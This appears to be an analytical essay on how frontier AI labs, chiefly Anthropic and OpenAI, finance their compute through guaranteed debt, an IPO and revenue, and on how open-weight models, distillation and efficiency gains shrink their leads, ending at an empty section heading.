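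The separate company holds the lease, the chips and the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks, and Broadcom, which supplies them, has promised to cover much of any loss. This promise, called a backstop, costs Broadcom nothing unless something goes wrong, and in the meantime Broadcom sells the hardware. The debt comes in three layers, or tranches.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Repaid | Broadcom backstop |
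|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Money from a sale goes to the A1 and A2 investors first, and Broadcom pays them anything they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The B investors get whatever is left.

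The gap between the two fixed rates puts an upper bound on what the backstop is worth. A2 pays 2.75 percentage points less than B, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion once the whole tranche is drawn. The backstop accounts for only part of that gap, because A2 investors have Broadcom's promise and are also repaid before B investors. If Anthropic defaulted owing $24 billion to the A investors and $4.5 billion to the B investors, the B investors would bear the first $4.5 billion of losses.

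- If the racks sold for $26 billion, the A investors would get all their money back without Broadcom, and the B investors would get $2 billion.
- If the racks sold for $15 billion, the A investors would need $9 billion from Broadcom, and the B investors would get nothing.

Broadcom's promise matters only in the second case. Being first in line protects the A investors in both cases, so they would accept less than 8.5% even without the promise. But the bound assumes that lenders would have supplied the whole sum at 8.5% without a backstop. They bought $4.5 billion of unbacked debt at that rate, and nobody knows what they would have charged for six or seven times as much.

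Even the maximum, $660 million a year, is under 2% of what Anthropic was paying for computing in the third quarter of 2026. The backstop probably matters more for the amount it lets Anthropic borrow. Insurers and pension managers can lend against Broadcom's promise, though they would not lend billions to a five-year-old company on its own credit.

In a second deal in October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley agreed to provide $63 billion for another separate company to buy Broadcom hardware and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Broadcom's support covers the senior debt, about $43.5 billion, which has first claim on the equipment. The supported share fell from 87% in the first deal to about 69%, and investors took on up to $19.5 billion of exposure without a promise from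 Broadcom, over four times as much as before. The banks did not publish the interest rates, so it is unclear what that cost Anthropic.

Mint reports that Broadcom's maximum liability in the second deal is $43 billion, which brings its total across the two deals to $72 billion. The rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that Broadcom's risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short time.

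### Google's promise to the landlords

The TPUs also need data centres to house them, and Epoch AI counts about $15.2 billion of loans for five such projects, which together have 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The loans range from $1.3 billion for a site called Abernathy to $5.7 billion for one called Meridian Arc. At each site, a project company borrows the money, builds the data centre and rents it to Fluidstack, a cloud company that provides the space to Anthropic. The rent repays the loans, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

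The developer TeraWulf is building Lake Mariner, the best-documented of the five. Fluidstack has leased it for ten years, with two options to extend for five years each. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes towards the debt. In return for this promise, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

The $3.2 billion loan for Lake Mariner, which Google backs, pays 7.75%. That is two percentage points more than the tranche that Broadcom backs, although Google is at least as good a guarantor. Epoch AI attributes the higher rate to possible construction delays and to the limits on Google's support, which takes effect only when the lease on each building begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction.

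As guarantors, Google and Broadcom normally have no more say over the equipment than their contracts give them. In a default, however, Broadcom could end up holding Anthropic's lease on the chips and Google could take over the buildings. These two Anthropic suppliers would then be in a strong position to decide who used the chips and buildings next. Each new project also needs a new guarantee, so a guarantor that wanted something from Anthropic could press for it by delaying the next guarantee, without breaking a contract.

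The BIS article *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls borrowing through such vehicles "shadow borrowing", because it works like debt but mostly stays off the balance sheets of the large cloud companies. It warns that trouble could spread when lenders call on guarantees. Anthropic's prospectus lists the company's own lease payments, but it is much harder to judge how many of the guarantees the guarantors could honor if several came due together.

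### Anthropic goes public

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first independent frontier lab to list its shares on a stock exchange. It sold 956.4 million shares at $83 each, and its seven co-founders sold another 23.6 million. The sales totaled $81.3 billion, the largest listing ever, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering. The co-founders received about $2 billion, and the company received the remaining $105 billion or so before fees.

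Investors had asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer. The price rose 17% on the first day, to $97.17, although the main American share indexes fell by more than 2%, according to Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day*. But by the start of December Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, according to Exame, less than the $1.5 trillion at which it had listed.

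With the $132 billion it already had, Anthropic now holds roughly $237 billion. If its commitments for the years after September 2027 fall due evenly, this cash would cover all its commitments into early 2029, not counting wages and other running costs, even if no customer or investor paid it another dollar. No single investor can make a company with that much cash run short by withholding money. At least in the short run, the claim that deep capital markets free a lab from its financial backers looks right for Anthropic.

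Public shareholders are also the backers with the least influence. They cannot withdraw their money from the company, and most hold too few shares to have much influence on their own. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, which weakens public shareholders further. They can sell their shares, and a low share price would hurt Anthropic if it wanted to issue more shares or pay staff with them, but this pressure is slow and imprecise.

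### Do many shareholders replace a few sponsors?

Anthropic's listing sold only about 5.4% of the company to the public, counting employees' options. Individual investors were to get up to a fifth of the offering (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), which would be around 1% of the company. Bankers told would-be buyers that existing backers would have priority. Mint puts Google's stake after the listing at about 13%, more than twice what the public bought.

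The seven buyers in the placement all supply Anthropic, directly or through another supplier. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* gives the amounts. Amazon did not take part but was already a large shareholder.

| Company | Shares bought in the placement | What it supplies | What it guarantees in the deals described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | TPUs and cloud computing | Part of the rent at five sites, and a $19 billion lease in Kentucky |
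| Nvidia | $10 billion | Graphics processors, mostly through cloud companies | Nothing |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Graphics processors | Nothing |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | TPU hardware | Up to $72 billion of chip debt |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | Cloud computing | Nothing |
| Micron | $1 billion | Memory chips | Nothing |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | Chip manufacturing | Nothing |

The suppliers in the placement paid the same price as the public and received non-voting shares, according to Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026). Anthropic could have listed without their money, which made up 24% of what the company and its founders raised in November. By comparison, Amazon and Nvidia contributed 66% of OpenAI's round earlier in the year.

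So public shareholders have replaced the sponsors as a source of cash, but they will not supply Anthropic with TPUs or guarantee leases, as Google does. Google's power over Anthropic comes mostly from its chips and its guarantees on several leases, and very little from its 13% stake. If Google sold the entire stake, Anthropic would still need both.

The suppliers' shareholdings may even make them less inclined to put pressure on Anthropic. A supplier that cut off Anthropic's chips would now damage its own investment, and Broadcom would risk having to pay the lenders. Google's stake, worth roughly $180 billion in early December, gives it a strong reason to want Anthropic to succeed even though the two are rivals, but probably not to give Anthropic first claim on every new batch of chips.

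### Was the test too easy?

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing, provided that established companies are willing to carry part of the risk. Lenders committed tens of billions of dollars against Anthropic's promises when the company was still small. They should be willing to lend more now that it is much larger, with a revenue run rate above $47 billion by May 2026.

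All this happened in a boom and may not hold in a downturn. Nobody has yet defaulted on one of these leases, so nobody knows what three-year-old TPUs would sell for if labs were failing. Some of the guarantors would be in trouble too. Google could pay Anthropic's rent from its advertising profits, but a collapse in AI spending would hit Broadcom's chip sales just as lenders called on its guarantee.

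Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) had set out the conditions for such a reversal in January, in the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom*. They expected AI companies to fund less of their investment from operating cash and more of it with debt, with a growing role for private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). They judged the danger to the wider economy moderate, but pointed out that share prices were far ahead of the pricing in debt markets and that the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations.

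Credit conditions worsened in the autumn, so that period is a somewhat better test. The usual measure is the spread, the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe government bond, given in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds over the three months to early December.

| Borrower | Typical rise in spread over three months |
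|---|---|
| Data-centre projects | 118 basis points |
| Chip makers | 30 basis points |
| Large cloud companies | 18 basis points |
| Oracle | 178 basis points |
| CoreWeave (unsecured bonds) | 557 basis points |

The labs' projects can bear the typical rise of 118 basis points, which adds about $180 million a year to the cost of $15.2 billion in new loans. Weaker borrowers have had a much harder time. Bonds for one data centre, Galaxy Helios, yielded 13% in early November, up from 9.875% when its owner sold them in July, according to CNA's *AI debt faces pressure as Democrats prepare to take over Congress*. Yields on the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, reached about 17.5%, and the company said it planned to avoid more borrowing of that kind through 2027.

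CoreWeave could still expect to borrow against its chips at 7% to 7.5%, ten points less than on its unsecured debt, with a loan covering more than 90% of the spending. Bonds for a data centre leased to Amazon also held up better than most, with a rise of 61 basis points. Lenders were still financing AI, but they wanted equipment they could seize or a rich company as the tenant. Anthropic's arrangements offer both, and its $63 billion deal went through in late October, at the end of the worst month for technology shares since March 2025.

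The objection is therefore partly right. The credit squeeze has not stopped Anthropic's building, and investors quoted by CNA saw little risk to projects for 2027 that were already under way. They were more worried about 2028 to 2030, since the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, plan laws on AI and data centres. But the squeeze has made guarantees more valuable, which makes labs more dependent on the few companies whose guarantees lenders still trust. Each percentage point added to the gap between interest rates on backed and unbacked debt increases what a guarantee could save on a $24 billion tranche by $240 million a year.

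The amount of debt needed could become a problem even without a crash. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the first TPU deal as the start of a programme for more than 20 gigawatts of computing for frontier labs by the end of 2028. At the first deal's price, 20 gigawatts would need up to $690 billion of debt. All AI companies together had issued a little over $500 billion of debt in 2026 by early December. If Broadcom backed the same proportion as in the first deal, it would be promising nearly $580 billion before repayments began, about eight times what it has promised so far. Lenders seem very unlikely to believe in a backstop of that size. Either they will have to take more of the risk themselves, as they did in October, or the labs will need other guarantors.

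### OpenAI's harder autumn

OpenAI had much less success raising money in the same market. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and given investors more time to join, according to Exame, which cites the Financial Times. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported an $11 billion investment in early November, apparently the first part of the round. The rest had not closed by December 1. SoftBank, the venture firm Sequoia and MGX are expected to take part.

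Investors' main complaint is about losses. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, against Anthropic's $567 million. Some of OpenAI's loss is pay in shares, which uses no cash, but the company still spends billions more each month than it takes in. The full $20 billion it is seeking would cover only about four and a half months of operating losses at the latest quarter's rate. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports that OpenAI also has no credit rating from the main agencies, which makes borrowing more expensive.

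A listing could raise much more, but OpenAI now doesn't expect to list until the first half of 2027. Anthropic's listing, which TechCentral.ie presents as the cause of the delay, can't be the whole explanation, because the New York Times had already reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. Its sources said that Altman refused to list at less than $1 trillion and that advisers were nervous about the market. Altman has publicly given AI safety as his reason for staying private in 2026. The delay means that OpenAI has to rely on private investors for longer, and those investors know this.

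The only concession known so far is a lower valuation, at which $20 billion buys about 1.6% of OpenAI instead of 1.4%. That is a modest concession for a company that burns so much cash, and it suggests that a leading lab keeps considerable freedom even when investors are reluctant. But OpenAI will seek more money within months, and investors who could get a lower price this time may ask for something else next time.

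## Whether a lab can live on its own revenue

A lab that pays its own way can turn down an investor's terms because it can do without the investor. It funds itself if its revenue, after it has paid to serve its customers, sell its models and employ its staff, still covers research and the next round of compute:

*revenue − serving − sales and partner fees − staff ≥ research + next round of compute*

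Research here means only the computing it uses, since researchers' pay counts under staff. If the left side is smaller, the difference is a shortfall that sponsors or capital markets must cover. A lab with savings can cover it for a while, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's savings came mostly from investors.

A lab's operating result shows whether it can pay for its present size, which is easier than paying for growth. The result leaves out most of the computing the lab has committed to buy in future, because accounts mainly record computing as suppliers deliver it.

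### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first six months of 2026. The table compares that revenue with the company's costs, using Tom's Hardware's estimates and the $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships given in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). The last cost is the remainder needed to produce the operating loss of $693 million.

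| January to June 2026 | Cost | Revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| Before any costs | | $16.29 billion (100%) |
| Serving customers | $2.38 billion | $13.91 billion (85%) |
| Partner fees, sales and marketing | $3.17 billion | $10.74 billion (66%) |
| Compute for training, research and internal use (at least) | $5.93 billion | $4.81 billion (30%) |
| Staff and all other operating costs | $5.50 billion | −$0.69 billion (−4%) |

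Anthropic fell short by about 4 cents for every dollar of revenue, compared with $1.84 in the same half of 2025. In that half of 2025, it kept 12% of its revenue after serving costs and 2% after also paying partner fees and marketing, so outside money paid for practically all of its research.

Anthropic's cash figures for 2026 look better than its operating loss. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). This is partly because some costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash. The company also attributed part of the improvement to the timing of customer payments and its own bills, which raises cash flow in one half-year but lowers it in the next.

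Anthropic had used up only $9.4 billion of its investors' money in the five years to June, according to a calculation by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Zvi quotes. Most of the money they supplied has not gone to cover losses and is a reserve for future computing bills. It presumably also reassures the suppliers and lenders who sign long contracts with the company.

### How durable the margins are

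Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, while its serving costs grew only 2.3 times. The company had ordered its computing well ahead, so its compute bill changed little when demand surged. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

Part of that gain came from a shortage of chips. A lab with more demand than its chips can meet has no idle machines to pay for, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the shortage held serving costs down. Anthropic warns that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it will support.

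Having too little hardware can also hurt a lab's finances, as it did in the third quarter, when Anthropic used expensive short-term compute. Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion to $17.5 billion, while revenue rose by $5.4 billion to $17 billion. Without the quarter's $2 billion non-cash charge for donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

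Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects Anthropic to have one or two more profitable quarters and then return to losses, Hindustan Times reports. Zvi considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most. It appears so far that Anthropic can roughly cover its costs at its present size, with little to spare if it misjudges demand.

Cutting research would not widen Anthropic's margins for long. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, which Zvi blames partly on customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, a lab loses sales when its models are weaker even briefly, so it has to keep paying for research just as it does for electricity.

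### Why the reported losses are so large

Anthropic's net loss, the figure in most headlines, is many times larger than its operating result. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives both.

| Quarter of 2026 | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Second | $974 million profit | $66.3 billion loss |
| Third | $567 million loss | $23.3 billion loss |

The gap comes mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When investors value a lab more highly, these notes increase its reported loss, even though it pays out no cash. Suppose a lender gives it $1 billion for a note that converts into 10 million shares worth $100 each. If the shares rise to $500, the note is worth $5 billion, and the lab must record the extra $4 billion as an expense.

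Revaluing the notes and similar rights to shares accounted for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion third-quarter loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). In the first half of the year, this revaluation came to $72.4 billion. That half also included a separate $8.76 billion of "other expenses", and Asianet Newsable found no explanation for them in the filing's summary pages.

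These charges don't add to the shortfall, but Anthropic's other shareholders do bear a cost. Amazon holds about $6.2 billion of notes that could convert into 1.84 billion shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). At the listing price of $83, those shares would be worth about $153 billion. The other shareholders give up that value because Amazon's notes come from agreements it signed in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic needed money and had much less revenue and far fewer backers to choose from.

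### Paying for the next round

Anthropic has promised to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. That is slightly more than the roughly $68 billion it would take in over a year if every quarter matched the third, when revenue was $16.96 billion.

This comparison is not a forecast of Anthropic's cash flow. Revenue will change over the year, and the company also has to pay staff and partners out of it. The commitments replace much of Anthropic's current compute spending, about $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, so adding them to its present costs would count some computing twice. Some contracts may lapse or end early, and the company may buy more short-term capacity.

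A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic would break even for the year if its revenue grew by 13% a quarter. This assumes that the $69.8 billion buys all its computing for the year. Its other costs in the third quarter, excluding pay in shares and charitable charges, were about $4.6 billion, or some $18 billion a year. With no revenue growth, Anthropic would be about $20 billion short, less than a tenth of the cash it had after the listing. If partner fees and selling costs took a fifth of each extra dollar of revenue and no other costs rose, it would break even at about $93 billion of revenue. The real threshold is higher, since Anthropic will surely hire more people, but its revenue grew by 47% in a quarter that was considered disappointing.

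Anthropic owes roughly $116 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. The same arithmetic puts its break-even revenue for that period at about $150 billion a year, more than twice the third-quarter rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that annual revenue must go even higher, to hundreds of billions of dollars, for the spending to pay off. According to the article, Anthropic will manage easily if exponential growth continues, but could struggle if demand for products such as its programming tool Claude Code is close to its limit.

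A lab has to order computing before it knows which of these will happen, so while it is growing quickly, even a profitable lab needs savings or someone willing to trust its forecast. Ordering less would make it independent sooner but risk another shortage.

### OpenAI's larger shortfall

OpenAI has not published a similar prospectus, but its audited accounts for 2025 were leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron and verified by the Financial Times, according to Cape Fear Advisors. They can be compared with Anthropic's 2025 revenue and its operating expenses of $12.65 billion, which Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports from a draft prospectus.

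| Lab and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | $1.60 | Audited, but leaked |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $1.76 | From a draft prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | $0.03 | Filed, but unaudited |

In 2025 Anthropic was, for its size, slightly further from supporting itself than OpenAI. Within months it had come most of the way to supporting itself, so a heavy loss in one year is poor evidence that a lab will always need sponsors. But Anthropic's position could worsen as quickly as it improved.

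In 2025, OpenAI was unusually dependent on one company. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, a supplier and shareholder. OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it earned from all its customers.

OpenAI's 2026 figures are less certain. It plans to spend $50 billion on compute this year, nearly four times its 2025 revenue. Its latest quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion according to press reports, which can't be checked against a public filing. OpenAI would need to grow very fast, cut spending sharply, or both before it could do without new investors.

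### Revenue that comes through suppliers

A lab that replaces investors' money with revenue still depends on its sponsors if they control its access to customers. Hindustan Times reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. These three companies are also Anthropic's suppliers, investors and rivals. Businesses can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

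Anthropic's selling costs rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Fees to channel partners, including the three cloud companies that sell Claude, account for $2.7 billion of the increase. If the cloud companies received all of that $2.7 billion, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar of Claude they sold. The actual share is probably lower, because other partners also took fees.

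| Of each $100 a customer spends on Claude | Bought directly | Bought through a cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's fee | none | up to about $35 |
| Serving, at the average cost | about $15 | about $15 |
| Left for research, staff and other costs | about $85 | about $50 or more |

If Claude runs on the same cloud company's machines, some of the $15 also goes to that company for running it, on top of what the company earns for selling it.

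By the withdrawal test, Anthropic would lose less than 48% of its revenue if the three cloud companies stopped selling its models, because many customers would sign up with Anthropic directly, which would also save it the fee. Others would need time to approve a new supplier, and some would switch to whichever model their cloud company still offered. The cloud companies would lose billions of dollars in fees, so they have little reason to stop selling the models.

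These suppliers can put pressure on Anthropic more easily by recommending their own models first. Anthropic warns investors that the suppliers could do this and can see its prices and commercial terms. A supplier that knows what a lab earns from its customers has a good idea of how much it can charge that lab for chips.

### Customers who can leave

Anthropic sells to many businesses, but a few provide a large share of its revenue. In 2025 its two biggest customers, both unnamed, each provided 12%. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that between January and September 2026 no customer provided more than 10% and the five largest together provided about 25%. National Herald's *Anthropic posts $80.7 billion first-half loss, largely from accounting charges* (2026) cites a draft in which two customers made up about a fifth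 of first-half sales. Both accounts could be right if those two customers each provided just under 10%.

Losing a fifth of third-quarter revenue, or $3.4 billion, would eliminate Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion for the quarter, even after the saving on partner fees, unless the company could also cut its computing costs. In the present shortage it probably could, by dropping short-term capacity, or it could sell the unused computing time to waiting customers. But in a slump it would still owe its suppliers for the chips and would have no buyers for the time.

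Most of Anthropic's customers could cut their spending quickly. Usage-based payments made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes, and many of its main customers have no long-term contract. The same flexibility helped Anthropic grow, because customers could buy more without negotiating a new deal. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier.

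Customers can also become dependent on a lab. Zapier, which sells automation software, polled 500 American executives, and 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier cut it off the next day. Such customers will not leave over a small price difference. But Jan Karstens, technology chief at the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams which had planned for any model to disappear barely noticed when Anthropic switched off its top models in June. A lab will find it harder to count on revenue from buyers who plan this way when it signs a ten-year contract for chips.

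## What happens when models become easy to reproduce

Customers can easily leave a lab only if another model does the same work at an acceptable price. By the summer of 2026 there were many such models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Augusto Marietti, head of the software company Kong, who said that use of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, had surged within a quarter because the flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief said that cheaper models could handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price.

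When models are easy to reproduce, a new lab needs less money from backers to start, but an established lab may lose the profits that would free it from its backers.

### How a capability gets cheaper to match

Matching an existing model gets cheaper as chips improve and as algorithms need less computing for the same result. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two in a formula:

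*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

Here f_h converts an investment *i* in dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts those operations into performance *p*. Chip progress raises f_h and algorithmic progress raises f_a. The number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy about every nine months. Together these rates would divide the cost of reaching a given accuracy by about 3.6 each year, or by about 160 over four years. The actual fall was similar, as training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

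Estimates of the gain from better algorithms alone vary. In one, the computing needed halves every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain a year, but an older study that Pilz and colleagues cite implies only 1.7-fold. For language models, Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Released | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Index score |
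|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and beat it with less than a sixth of the compute, which implies efficiency rose almost threefold a year or more. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the compute, a gain that is probably too fast to come from better algorithms alone. Some labs also use their chips badly. Grok 4, for example, apparently took 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored no better, although Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

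Followers can also copy methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several labs built their own within months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months. Ideas spread through papers and researchers who change jobs, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it.

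But the large labs also learn from the small ones. Kimi K3 connects its network's layers in a new way that matched the standard design with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Since Moonshot has published the model's parameters, any richer lab can study the design and use it on ten times as many chips.

Anyone who downloads a model's open weights avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100s. A customer who switches to it no longer depends on the lab, but still has to get access to enough chips.

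### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a follower sends a frontier model many prompts and trains its own model on the replies, without seeing the original's parameters. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google has complained of similar attempts, including one in which an actor allegedly prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times.

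Distilling a model takes little data by the industry's standards. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, transfers narrow skills more easily than broad knowledge. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 94% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97%. On GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, it scored 62% against R1's 72%. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA.

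Epoch AI tentatively concludes that, across a broad range of tasks, a follower without distillation would need several times as much compute, but probably not ten times as much. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. On those numbers, distillation can keep such labs near the frontier but can't take them past it. Frontier labs can also withhold their best models or sell them only to chosen customers, which leaves followers with less to copy.

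### What DeepSeek's training bill covered

The best-known evidence that frontier models had become cheap to train was DeepSeek's own technical report on V3, from December 2024, which gave a training cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.8 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

That sum covers only the official training run. DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and its experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. The sum also excludes staff pay, and it is based on an hourly price for chips, so it doesn't show what a lab must spend to own a cluster.

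These omissions are large. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on computing for experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can copy from the leaders. So $5.6 million is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the run for a lab that already has DeepSeek's recipe, team and access to chips. A new lab would need to spend far more to get those first.

DeepSeek was still very efficient. Epoch AI estimates that R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took about a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

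### How far behind the open models are

From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up when the difference between its score and the leading model's is within the margin of error. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer lags.

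| What the measurement compares | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models, overall, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Open and closed models, hacking skills, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, overall, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

The July figure comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the October figure from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI also made the comparison of Chinese and American models. The lag shows no clear trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had shrunk, while Epoch AI found that the overall lag had grown slightly, from three months to four.

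The four-month estimate is more likely too low than too high. Epoch AI acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers tune them to the public ones. It also acknowledges that closed labs don't always release their best work. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although faulty hosting by outside providers may have lowered open models' scores on the private tests.

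All these figures are also backward-looking. They give the age of the frontier model that an open model has just matched, a distinction scaling01 draws clearly in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A lab deciding whether to spend billions on a new model needs to know how long rivals will take to match it, which nobody can measure in advance.

Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, made the gap look very small. It scored 57 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 60 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, but users who compared models' answers on the Arena website ranked it higher. They also preferred its code for web pages to every other model's.

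The gap was still wide on harder tasks. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math questions, while some American models solved close to 90%.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar gap when they tested the model's hacking skills. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests:

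- On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run any code he liked. The leading American models did so for 20 flaws on average.
- In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, against six and seven for the two best.

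The assessment was preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall score rests only on the first test. The institutes had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the results suggest. But a model that anyone can now download broke into an undefended network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results. That would make sense, because a lab that distills a model can copy only the answers it gets, and the public versions of the American models have safeguards against writing exploits. But Moonshot may also have had too little compute or focused on other things.

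### Why cheap copies can raise or lower the need for sponsors

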